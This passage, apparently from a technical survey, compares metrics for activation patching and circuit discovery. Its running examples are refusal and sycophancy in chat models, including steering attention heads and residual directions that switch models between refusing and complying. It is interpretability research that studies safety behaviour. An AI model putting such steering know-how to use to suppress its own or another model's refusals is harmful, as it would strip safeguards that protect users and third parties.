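Attribution patching is one of two variants of the method that take less compute or are simpler. The paper gives the difference between the head's two activations as corrupted minus clean, but patching clean activations into the corrupted run requires clean minus corrupted. The printed sign would reverse the ranking, but it is probably a misprint, since this variant performed as well as exact patching.

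The other variant sets the head's output to zero on the corrupted prompt. It doesn't need clean activations, but it still needs the two stored responses. A head that promotes refusal only on harmful requests may do very little when the request is about flowers, so zeroing its output there may reveal nothing.

### Steering the selected heads

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the rankings on SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-13B and Qwen-14B by steering, which means changing the selected heads' activations to push the model towards the behaviour. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for showing the behaviour, staying relevant and being fluent.

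They compared the heads with two baselines. One chose heads at random. The other trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each head's activations and chose the heads whose probes best separated the two kinds of response. Averaged over all models, tasks, steering methods and settings, success was 0.40 for both exact and attribution patching, 0.34 for probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for knockouts.

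Results vary widely between tasks and steering methods, which the averages don't show. The table gives the results for SOLAR-10.7B. Difference-in-means steering adds to a head's activation the difference between its average activations on the two sets of prompts, while mean steering replaces the activation with a scaled average from the clean prompts.

| Task | Steering method | Exact patching | Probes | Random heads |
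|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Refusal | Mean | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | Difference in means | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy | Mean | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Verse | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Verse | Mean | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

For verse, patching found much better heads than probes with one steering method and much worse heads with the other. Probes also found better heads for verse with mean steering in Qwen-14B, and for refusal in OLMo-13B with both difference-in-means steering and ReFT, which learns its intervention from examples. In 18 comparisons with the two baselines for each steering method, at least one variant of patching was significantly better in 94% with difference-in-means steering, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT.

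Steering success is indirect evidence about the metric because it depends on the steering method as well as the ranking, and some behaviours are easy to steer from almost anywhere. In the sycophancy task, steering a random 3% of heads could reach 100% success on the haiku prompts. On some models and tasks, steering every head at once worked as well as steering the selected ones. The results show that the log ratio often picks useful heads for steering, but faithfulness and necessity tests are needed to determine whether those heads normally produce the behaviour.

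### Joint scores and next-token averages

A researcher can average a response's token log-probabilities instead of summing them. For a single response, the sum and the average differ only by a factor of the number of tokens. They can rank components differently when the data contain responses of different lengths, because the sum gives longer responses more weight.

Metrics differ more fundamentally in the text on which the model bases its predictions. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines two metrics for multi-token answers. Both compare the model's predictions with and without a patch using KL divergence, a non-negative measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

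1. Next-token patching fixes the expected answer and adds up the divergences at each of its positions. The earlier tokens are always the correct ones.
2. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of all possible sequences of n tokens. This amounts to adding up the same kind of divergence, but averaged over all the texts that the unpatched model might have written up to each position.

Researchers can compute the next-token version exactly, and Sun used it for experiments on addition. It measures effects one step at a time along a single path. The joint version accounts for the many ways a reply could develop, which matters more for a refusal than for a sum. But the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so in practice researchers have to approximate the joint version.

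The log ratio from Generative Causal Mediation falls between the two. It scores whole sequences, but only two of them, with each token conditioned on the earlier tokens in the same sequence.

### The shared-prefix token comparison

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, introduced a next-token metric that avoids choosing proxy tokens by hand. The researcher feeds the same stored response to the clean and corrupted runs. At each position t, both runs therefore continue the same response text, and the researcher notes the most likely next token in each: aₜ in the clean run and bₜ in the corrupted run. The metric is the average logit difference between these tokens,

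m = (1/|D|) Σ [zₜ(aₜ) − zₜ(bₜ)], with t running over D,

where zₜ is a token's logit at position t and D is the set of positions at which aₜ and bₜ differ. Positions where the runs agree drop out because they would contribute zero.

The two tokens stay fixed while the researcher patches components, so each term has the same advantages as an ordinary logit difference. One pass over the response covers every position.

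Cheng and colleagues developed the metric to study refusal steering, so their clean and corrupted runs use the same prompt with and without a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations. The circuits they found with the metric contained roughly a tenth of the eligible edges. In Gemma 2 2B, the most likely token differed between the two runs at 40,473 of 153,896 positions, about a quarter.

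Two runs can prefer different tokens without behaving differently. The metric counts "cannot" versus "can't" the same as "cannot" versus "can". It also ignores a position where both runs prefer "cannot" but one gives it a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95. Averaging over many responses reduces the effect of accidental differences in wording, but it can't remove differences that regularly accompany the behaviour, such as a more formal tone.

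The choice of stored text also matters, because the model has to predict different tokens in a refusal than in a helpful answer. Cheng and colleagues used both kinds of text, for harmful and for harmless prompts.

### Length bias and prefix bias

Two biases affect metrics based on stored responses. Length bias arises because long responses contribute more tokens. Prefix bias arises because the first few words of a stored refusal already show that the response is a refusal. Under teacher forcing, the model receives those words as input even if it would never have generated them, so a component can make the later tokens more likely without influencing whether the model refuses.

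Suppose that one stored refusal has 10 tokens and another has 128, and that each is recognisable as a refusal after eight. Head A raises the log-probability of one decisive word among the first eight tokens by 2. Head B has no effect on those tokens but raises every later one by 0.05, because it helps to continue a refusal that is already under way. Neither head affects the compliant responses. Their effects on the metric are:

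| Scoring method | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 10-token refusal | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Sum, 128-token refusal | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Average of the two sums | 2.00 | 3.05 |
| Average of the two per-token scores | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| First eight tokens only | 2.00 | 0 |

Head B ranks first on the average of the sums, although it never affects whether the model refuses. Almost all of its score comes from the longer refusal.

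Real datasets can be just as uneven. For the same 83 harmful prompts in Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues had 592 positions from refusals and 7,029 from compliant answers, or about 7 and 85 per prompt. If every position has equal weight, the compliant answers account for 92% of the average. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues limited this problem by storing responses of about the same length.

Unequal response lengths within a pair cause a further error when a patch damages the model. Suppose a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1. A refusal of 7 tokens loses 0.7 and a compliant answer of 85 tokens loses 8.5, so the log ratio rises by 7.8 in favour of refusal. The component would look like a strong cause of refusal even though the patch only made the model worse at predicting text. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately would expose the error, because both fall. *Temporal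 Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers alongside their logit difference when patching Qwen3-4B.

The evidence for prefix bias comes from models without safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The models produced harmful answers 68.6% and 85.4% of the time, respectively. When the researchers began the response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A model can evidently learn from ordinary text to continue a refusal safely. The likelihood of the later tokens in a stored refusal may therefore reflect general language ability more than the mechanism that makes a chat model refuse.

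Subtracting the score of the compliant response doesn't solve this. It removes the contribution of a component that helps equally with all text, but head B helps only with text that is already a refusal. The shared-prefix comparison helps somewhat, because it drops positions where both runs would continue the refusal with the same word, but it still counts positions where they would use different words.

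### Length normalisation and truncation

Length normalisation divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens:

m = (1/n₊) log P(r₊ | p) − (1/n₋) log P(r₋ | p),

where n₊ and n₋ are the two lengths. Cheng and colleagues used a weighted version of this difference to train steering vectors, though not as a patching metric. In the damage example, each response loses 0.1 per token, so the metric doesn't change.

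In the example with two heads, normalisation ranks head A first, but 93% of head A's score now comes from the short refusal. The decisive word is one of 10 tokens in the short refusal and one of 128 in the long one. On the long refusal, head B still scores higher than head A, at 0.047 against 0.016. Dividing a refusal's score by its length rescales both heads equally, so normalisation changes only how much each response counts and can't correct prefix bias within a response.

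Truncation deals with both biases by scoring only the first few tokens. It works well if the behaviour is decided early, and there is good evidence that refusal often is. Qi and colleagues found that the predictions of safety-trained and base models over harmful answers differ much more at the first few tokens than later. *CircuitSteer* (2026) likewise describes refusal as typically decided at the first generated token. Cheng and colleagues trained steering vectors on 512-token responses and got significantly better results when they used only the first 64 tokens.

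How early the decision comes depends on how the model was trained. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses, mainly changed the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on augmented safety data affected the tokens more evenly. All three models in the study by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues were trained with DPO, so many of the 128 tokens in each refusal may have added little information about the decision.

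Newer safety training can move the decision later. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found that their predictions on safety prompts differed strongly from the base model's throughout the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer. The difference between the aligned and unaligned models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token where the model states its decision, and then faded. A cut-off after eight tokens would probably miss that token. Both studies measured where training changed the model's predictions, which may not be where a patched component has its effect. They still make a fixed cut-off hard to justify for such models, and a window around the decision is safer.

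Truncation works less well for verse and criticism. In an example published by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, the critical reply to a haiku first grants that the poem evokes the season and only then finds fault with its transitions, so the reply's first few words would hardly distinguish it from praise.

A researcher can look for a suitable cut-off by plotting a component's effect at each position, but effects on single tokens are noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) found that these effects depended heavily on the kind of token, so it grouped its results by part of speech. Patching one position took about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor, so a response of 128 tokens would take about an hour. A faster check is to rank the components at several cut-offs, such as 8, 32 and 128 tokens. A component that ranks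 highly only at the longest cut-off may affect how the response continues but not which response the model begins.

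## KL divergence over the full output distribution

KL divergence compares the probabilities of every possible next token in one run with those in another. It therefore doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance how the behaviour will be worded, whereas proxy tokens and stored responses do.

### Definition and order of the arguments

For two probability distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

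KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(t) · log[p(t) / q(t)], with t running over all tokens.

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Swapping P and Q usually changes the value, because KL divergence weights the log-ratios by the first distribution. Suppose a word has probability 0.001 in the reference run, and a patch raises it to 0.10 while every other word shrinks in proportion. The divergence is 0.10 nats with the reference run first and 0.37 with the patched run first. If the patch instead lowers the word from 0.10 to 0.001, the two values are swapped. So KL(reference‖patched) is more sensitive to a patch that suppresses words that were likely in the reference run, and KL(patched‖reference) to one that promotes words that were very unlikely. The formulas below put the reference run first unless otherwise noted.

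The reference can be either of the two unpatched runs. For noising, the clean run is the natural choice, because KL(clean‖patched) starts at zero and grows as the patch disturbs the output. For denoising there are two options. KL(corrupted‖patched) measures how far the patch has moved the model from its starting point, and KL(clean‖patched) measures how far it still is from the clean run. The second option leads directly to a faithfulness ratio:

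F(C) = 1 − KL(clean‖C only) / KL(clean‖corrupted).

A circuit that reproduces the clean distribution exactly scores 1, and no circuit can score higher.

### The case from automated circuit discovery

The main arguments for KL come from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from the corrupted prompt and computes how much this increases the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the remaining circuit. If the increase is below a threshold, it removes the edge permanently.

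KL works for any next-token prediction because it needs no right or wrong answer. With KL, a circuit also can't outscore the original model. When an early version of ACDC maximised the logit difference on the Mary-and-John sentences, the circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, against a reference value of 3.55. Some small circuits later exceeded 15, a score at which a circuit no longer describes what the model does.

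Trying to match the model's logit difference, instead of maximising it, made ACDC's result depend on the order of its search. Whether the algorithm kept an edge depended on whether the circuit's logit difference was above or below the model's when it reached that edge. With KL divergence, matching the model and minimising the metric are the same, because the full model's divergence from itself is zero.

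Conmy and colleagues also tested how well each metric recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the edges of those circuits from all other edges. Subnetwork Probing, a second method, uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the docstring task, a small model fills in a variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

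| Task | ACDC, task metric | ACDC, KL | Subnetwork Probing, task metric | Subnetwork Probing, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.589 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.823 |
| Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.853 | 0.812 | 0.806 |
| Docstring | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.937 |

KL made a large difference to ACDC on two tasks, but to Subnetwork Probing on only one. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard for comparison, as the researchers acknowledge, because they probably include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. ACDC's best-known result used the difference in probability between right and wrong years as its metric instead of KL. In that run, the algorithm selected 68 of about 32,000 edges for the greater-than task, all of them in the hand-found circuit.

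KL should also help to find components that work against the right answer, since removing them changes the output. On the Mary-and-John sentences, ACDC never recovered the heads that do this when it maximised the logit difference. It recovered them with KL, but only at a threshold so low that the circuit grew to 443 edges and included several undocumented heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different combinations of method and metric find different parts of this circuit, and none recovers all of it.

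In the docstring task, ACDC run with KL divergence at one threshold found a 34-edge circuit that closely resembles the hand-found one but does not perform the task. The full model favours the correct variable name by a logit difference of 0.48, while this circuit favours wrong names by 1.7. The circuit's KL divergence from the full model is 1.2 nats, which does not show that the preference has reversed. A lower threshold gave a 258-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.58. When ACDC optimised the logit difference directly, it found a 98-edge circuit with a difference of 0.32.

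Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL was "the least flawed of all metrics we tried". That is reasonable for their language tasks, where the prompt leaves little open except the answer. At the start of a refusal, much more of the distribution can change without affecting whether the model refuses.

### No sign and no subject

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend KL for comparing a model's full output, but warn that it also tracks variation the researcher may not care about. KL does not show whether a change is towards or away from the behaviour, or related to it at all.

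An example with invented numbers shows both problems. In it, each possible next token begins a refusal, begins a compliant answer, or does neither.

| Outcome | Corrupted run | Clean run | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Compliance | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Patches A and B both copy clean activations into the corrupted run, and both halve the probability of compliance. Patch A moves the lost probability to refusal, while patch B moves it to unrelated text and leaves the probability of refusal unchanged. KL(corrupted‖patched) is 0.509 nats for both patches. The loss of compliance contributes 0.624 in each case, and the outcome that gains probability contributes −0.115. That second term is the same for both patches because refusal and unrelated text have equal probability in the corrupted run. Reversing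 the arguments doesn't distinguish the patches either, since both then score 0.839 nats.

Changing the reference run does help. The corrupted run is 2.46 nats from the clean run. Patch A reduces that distance to 0.42, and patch B only to 2.38. By the faithfulness ratio, A recovers 83% of the gap and B 3%. A researcher who uses plain KL for denoising should therefore measure the distance to the clean run.

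Even then, near the clean run, the score doesn't show whether a circuit refuses more or less than the full model. Suppose one circuit refuses with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.74, and in each case the remaining probability is split evenly between compliance and other text. Both have a faithfulness of 0.97, although the first refuses more than the model and the second refuses less.

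A harder problem is that KL also measures changes in wording, because different wordings of a refusal start with different tokens. Suppose the clean run gives "I" (as the start of "I can't") a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.30, and a noising patch swaps the two. The model is as likely to refuse as before, but the divergence from the clean run is 0.21 nats. A patch that keeps the mix of wordings but cuts the probability of refusal from 0.90 to 0.615 has the same divergence. Adding up the probabilities of all refusal openings before computing KL would remove this error, as the table above does by treating refusal as one outcome, but it requires a list of refusal tokens, which KL was supposed to make unnecessary.

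### Directional KL

Cheng and colleagues give KL a sign by using both unpatched runs as references. Their directional KL is

m = KL(corrupted‖patched) − KL(clean‖patched).

The metric m rises when a patch moves the output away from the corrupted run or towards the clean run. In the example, m is −2.46 before patching, 0.09 after patch A and −1.87 after patch B, so the effects are 2.55 for A and 0.59 for B. The table compares these effects with those measured by the other metrics.

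| Change in the metric | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| KL(corrupted‖patched) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reduction in KL(clean‖patched) | 2.04 | 0.08 |
| Directional KL | 2.55 | 0.59 |
| Log-sum-exp margin, refusal against compliance | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| Refusal log-odds | 2.94 | 0 |

Directional KL separates the patches much better than the distance from the corrupted run does, but it still gives B an effect of 0.59. Of this, 0.51 comes from the first term, which increases with any move away from the corrupted run. Only the refusal log-odds give B an effect of exactly zero, because they depend solely on the probability of refusal.

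Expanding the two divergences shows what the metric computes. The terms that involve only the unpatched runs are constant, and the softmax denominator of the patched run cancels because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. This leaves

m = constant + Σ [p_clean(t) − p_corrupted(t)] · z(t),

where z(t) is the logit of token t in the patched run. Directional KL is thus a weighted logit difference over the whole vocabulary. Tokens that are more likely in the clean run have positive weights, and those that are more likely in the corrupted run have negative ones. In the example, the weights for refusal, compliance and other text are 0.85, −0.85 and 0, so directional KL is exactly 0.85 times the log-sum-exp margin.

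The metric therefore has the main strength of a logit difference: it is linear in the logits and nearly linear in what each component writes to the residual stream. Its weights come from the two runs, so nobody has to choose a target or rival token.

Directional KL also has the weaknesses of a logit difference. A patch can raise it merely by damaging the model, as patch B does. It lacks the upper limit that made KL attractive for circuit discovery. The circuit that refuses with a probability of 0.98 has a faithfulness of 1.29 on directional KL, compared with 0.97 on the distance to the clean run.

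The weights also cover every difference between the two prompts, including topic, so a component that only carries the topic can score highly.

### Steered and unsteered runs

Cheng and colleagues use the same prompt for their clean and corrupted runs, with and without a steering vector for refusal, which avoids differences in topic. They keep only prompts on which steering changes the response from refusal to compliance or the reverse. Their main metric is the shared-prefix token comparison.

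They scored edges with EAP-IG, but instead of blending two prompts they increased the strength of the steering vector in ten steps and averaged the gradients. They considered only edges from the steering layer onwards, because the steered and unsteered runs are identical before it. They then measured faithfulness by steering the model while resetting every edge outside the circuit to its unsteered value. The table shows how many edges each model needed to reach 85% faithfulness.

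| Model | Eligible edges | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Two checks support the selection. The edges left out of the circuit had near-zero faithfulness on their own at every circuit size, and in Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice as large stayed below 10% faithfulness. However, these circuits transmit the effect of an added vector. When a model refuses a harmful request without steering, it may also depend on earlier layers that detect the harm, which this method leaves out.

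The logit difference compares only two tokens at each position, while steering changes the whole distribution. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the search with directional KL. They preferred it to plain KL because plain KL can assign high importance to an edge that moves the output away from both runs.

The directional KL analysis of Gemma 2 2B included only positions where the divergence between the steered and unsteered runs reached a threshold.

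| Metric | Positions kept | Share of all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Directional KL, threshold 0 | 153,896 | 100% |
| Directional KL, threshold 1 | 31,100 | 20% |
| Directional KL, threshold 5 | 2,423 | 1.6% |
| Logit difference | 40,473 | 26% |

The two ways of filtering can keep different positions. If the probability of "cannot" is 0.95 in the steered run and 0.55 in the unsteered one, with the other tokens scaled in proportion, the divergence is 0.41 nats. Directional KL therefore includes the position at threshold 0 and excludes it at threshold 1, while the logit difference excludes it. When two wordings are almost tied and steering only just reverses their order, the logit difference includes the position even though the divergence is close to zero. No threshold can separate wording from behaviour, because a confident switch from "cannot" to "can't" can also produce a large divergence.

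All of these circuits had similar faithfulness. Threshold 1 was slightly better on average across circuit sizes, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may be because it removes noisy positions. Threshold 5 was slightly worse, perhaps because it removes too many positions. They kept the logit difference as their main metric because it is more established, and used directional KL to check robustness.

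The agreement is less surprising because directional KL is itself a weighted logit difference. At a position where each run puts nearly all its probability on a different token, those two tokens have weights close to 1 and −1, so the two metrics are almost equal. The study also defines faithfulness by the logit difference, so the comparison tests whether edges chosen with directional KL can recover the logit difference. It does not test which metric tracks refusal better.

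Similar faithfulness is evidence that both metrics yield workable circuits, but it doesn't show that those circuits contain the same edges, since a model may have several sets of edges that can transmit the same effect. Cheng and colleagues report edge overlap of about 90% or more between circuits for different steering vectors. They divide the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit, so a small circuit wholly inside a larger one counts as complete overlap. They don't report the overlap between circuits found with the logit difference and those found with directional KL.

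### Small effects

Plain KL is poorly suited to measuring components with small effects, because near the reference run it grows with the square of the change in the logits. A component with half the effect of another therefore gets about a quarter of the score.

Suppose that refusal begins with a single token whose probability is 0.05 in the corrupted run, and that ten components each add 0.1 to its logit. Patching one component gives a KL(corrupted‖patched) of 0.00024 nats. The ten separate scores sum to 0.0024, but patching all ten together gives 0.032, about 13 times as much. The separate effects on the logit, however, add up exactly. Plain KL would therefore make a behaviour that depends on many small contributions appear to have hardly any causes.

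The same property makes attribution patching fail. KL(clean‖patched) is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero, and so is the estimate for every component. EAP-IG avoids this by averaging gradients at blended inputs, where the divergence is no longer at its minimum. Directional KL doesn't have the problem because its weights are nonzero at both runs.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. They took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and patched the difference between the two dialogues' activations into the residual stream. The KL divergence between the patched and unpatched next-token distributions was on the order of 10⁻⁸, which was too small to use, so they left KL divergence out of their analysis.

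Other measures of the same patches showed clear effects. The five most likely next tokens with and without the patch overlapped by 97% for patches in the first layers, but by only about 67% by layer 32. The cosine dissimilarity between the patched and unpatched activations in the last layer, which is zero when the vectors point the same way, rose to about 0.40.

These results are compatible if the model was almost certain of its next token. The other four tokens in the top five would then have tiny probabilities, so replacing some of them would barely change the KL. The low KL would correctly measure how little the immediate output changed, but it would be useless for ranking layers and would not measure effects that appear later in the response.

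A value near 10⁻⁸ may also be mostly rounding error. KL adds positive and negative terms that nearly cancel when two distributions are close, so small errors in the terms can exceed the total. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured how this affects circuit discovery. They removed edges one at a time, scored each by the KL from the clean output, and compared the scores with high-precision values computed from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was more than 10% off or negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be.

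| Task and model | Wrong scores, single precision | Negative scores, single precision | Top 1,000 edges recovered, single precision | Top 1,000 edges recovered, half precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 19% | 1,449 | 100% | 96% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 46% | 3,271 | 100% | 70% |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 4,401 | 100% | 38% |

In single precision, the usual default, the errors affect scores below about 10⁻⁶. They can change which minor edges pass a threshold but hardly alter the ranking of the largest ones. In half precision (the 16-bit format FP16), which researchers often use to fit large models into memory, the top of the ranking can be wrong too. The median score was also much smaller in GPT-2 medium (3 × 10⁻⁸) than in GPT-2 small (9 × 10⁻⁷). If this trend continues, the problem will be worse in larger chat models.

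Setting negative scores to zero, a common remedy, hides the error without correcting it. Fixing only the KL function isn't enough either, because the probabilities it receives have already been rounded. Yang and colleagues instead compute the divergence directly from the logits with a formula that adds only non-negative terms. In half precision, this recovered at least 99.9% of the top 1,000 edges in all three settings.

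## Scores from classifiers and judges of generated text

KL divergence and the other metrics so far are computed from next-token probabilities. A researcher can instead let the patched model write a reply and label it with a word list, a trained classifier or another language model. The label can take the whole reply into account, so the researcher doesn't have to predict how a refusal will begin. But generating replies takes far more compute, the rates calculated from the labels are noisy, and attribution patching can't use the labels because they have no gradient.

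### Patch, generate, label

The procedure has three steps.

1. Patch a component and let the model write a reply.
2. Label the reply 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is not.
3. Repeat this for every prompt and average the labels to get the refusal rate.

The component's indirect effect is the refusal rate with the patch minus the rate without it. Arditi and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens per reply and always chose the most likely next token, so a given prompt and intervention produce the same reply each time.

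The researcher also has to decide whether to keep patching as the reply grows. Patching only the prompt is simpler, and the change can still affect later tokens through attention. The alternative is dynamic patching, which *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) uses to copy neurons' activations from one model into another. At each step, both models process the text so far, the receiving model predicts the next token using the copied activations, and the researcher adds that token to the text for both. When the activations come from a different prompt instead of a different model, the source run has to process a reply that the model might never have generated from that prompt.

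### Word lists, classifiers and ratings

Substring matching is the simplest way to label a reply. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 12 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". This is fast and reproducible, but the phrases also occur in helpful answers. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of medical advice that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling".

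*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 replies that a phrase filter had flagged as refusals. The check confirmed 63 of them, including all 54 that began with a listed phrase but only 9 of the 13 in which the phrase came later. It covered only flagged replies, so it did not measure how many refusals the filter missed. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that a substring detector missed most soft refusals, which deflect a request without openly declining it.

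Trained classifiers use the whole reply. Llama Guard 2 labels a reply as safe or unsafe. WildGuard has separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. *WildGuard* (2024) compares several methods on replies that three people had labelled. The table gives F1 scores for detecting refusals. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are refusals with the share of refusals that the method flags, and a perfect score is 100.

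| Method | All prompts | Harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 66.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.8 | 82.2 |
| WildGuard | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4 | 92.4 | 93.9 |

Llama Guard 2 does much better on harmful prompts because a safe reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal. When the request is harmless, such as one for a pie recipe, answering and refusing are equally safe, so a safety label is useless for an experiment that copies refusal into a harmless run. The scores for GPT-4 and WildGuard may be slightly too high, because the researchers used GPT-4 to label training data for WildGuard and to decide which test labels to recheck.

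*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap between classifiers and word lists. WildGuard agreed with human labels on 96.3% of replies, and string matching on 90.0%. These figures exclude replies on which the three annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest to classify.

For sycophancy, researchers often use a graded rating. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, GPT-4.1-mini rates each reply from 0 to 100 for excessive agreement, praise and validation. A rating can be made finer by using the judge's probabilities for all possible ratings instead of only its final answer:

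expected rating = Σ r · P(r), with r running over the ratings.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) uses this formula with ratings from 1 to 5 to study the inner workings of judge models. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5 for one reply, and 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 for another. The most likely rating is 4 both times, but the expected ratings are 4.2 and 3.7.

### Refusal score and safety score

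Arditi and colleagues reported two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains a listed phrase, and the safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2 labels the reply safe. They published three replies, all from modified models, for which the two scores differ.

| Reply | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to help prove that the Earth is flat, then explains that it is round | 0 | 1 |
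| Answers a request about bombs with what amounts to a bath-bomb recipe | 0 | 1 |
| Declines a harmful request, then outlines an answer anyway | 1 | 0 |

In the first two cases the model neither refuses nor does harm. A patch that produced such replies would lower the refusal score as much as one that made the model comply fully. In the third case the refusal has no practical effect, but the refusal score stays at 1.

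Neither score measures whether the text makes sense. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) published a reply that is little more than the word "the" repeated, which string matching counts as a non-refusal. They also found Llama Guard unreliable on such text, but they describe the error inconsistently. In the main text, it gives incoherent replies low risk scores, while in the appendix it flags nonsense as unsafe. They switched to the HarmBench classifier, which is instructed not to count irrelevant or harmless replies as harmful.

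The choice of score can also change comparisons between whole models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* measured how often Gemma models refuse harmless requests. For fine-tuned versions, Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower refusal rates than string matching. For the base model, Llama Guard 3 gave 3.2% and string matching gave 0.4%, a difference the researchers attribute to base models not using standard refusal phrases. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that refusal rates alone did not explain which of four large models gave the safest answers.

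A study of refusal should therefore use a refusal label as its main metric, with safety and coherence labels to help interpret changes in the refusal rate. If a patch lowers that rate but the replies are still harmless, the researcher should read some of them before concluding that the patched component supports refusal.

### Refusals that develop during generation

Generated replies can reveal false positives in a metric that covers only the opening words. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, copied activations from a harmful run of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into a matched harmless one. For each patch, they measured the likelihood of the stored phrase "I'm sorry" and let the model write a full reply. Some patches made the phrase much more likely without causing a refusal, because the model wrote "I'm" and continued with "happy".

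False negatives are also possible, especially in reasoning models, which may write a long text before they answer. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They subtracted the model's mean activation on benign prompts from its mean activation on harmful ones to get a harm direction, and added this direction at layer 10. They then applied the unembedding matrix at later layers to measure the change in the log-probability of refusal tokens.

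| Layer | Change in refusal-token log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

The direction does not promote refusal when judged by the output of this single pass. But when Kompella and Mahajan added it again at every generation step, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts that it had previously answered (95% confidence interval: 50% to 78%) and only 4% of benign prompts. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts.

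The two tests differ in the intervention as well as the metric, so they don't show that a judge would have detected an effect of the single addition. The unsteered log-probability at the output was also −38.4, so refusal tokens were practically impossible there. The model may have been about to write something else, such as its reasoning, and a later reading might have shown an effect. The result is still good evidence that a single reading can miss a strong cause of refusal when the model builds its answer over many tokens.

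A reply has to be long enough for the judge to label it. Kompella and Mahajan also edited individual attention heads and found refusal rates of 0% to 6%, compared with 3% for the unmodified model. But most of these replies reached the length limit before the model had committed to an answer, so the low rates are weak evidence that the heads don't affect refusal.

### Cost and sampling error

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, or 784 in total. Testing every head on 64 prompts requires generating 784 × 64 = 50,176 replies, or up to 25.7 million tokens at 512 tokens per reply. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all 784 heads with only three passes per prompt, or 192 in total.

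A well-funded project could afford 50,176 replies, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two judge models to label more than 7.1 million. Testing edges would be harder to afford. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* considers 260,956 candidate edges in the first part of Qwen2.5-7B alone, and testing each on 64 prompts would take 16.7 million replies.

Sampling error is a problem even when compute is cheap. For a refusal rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error is

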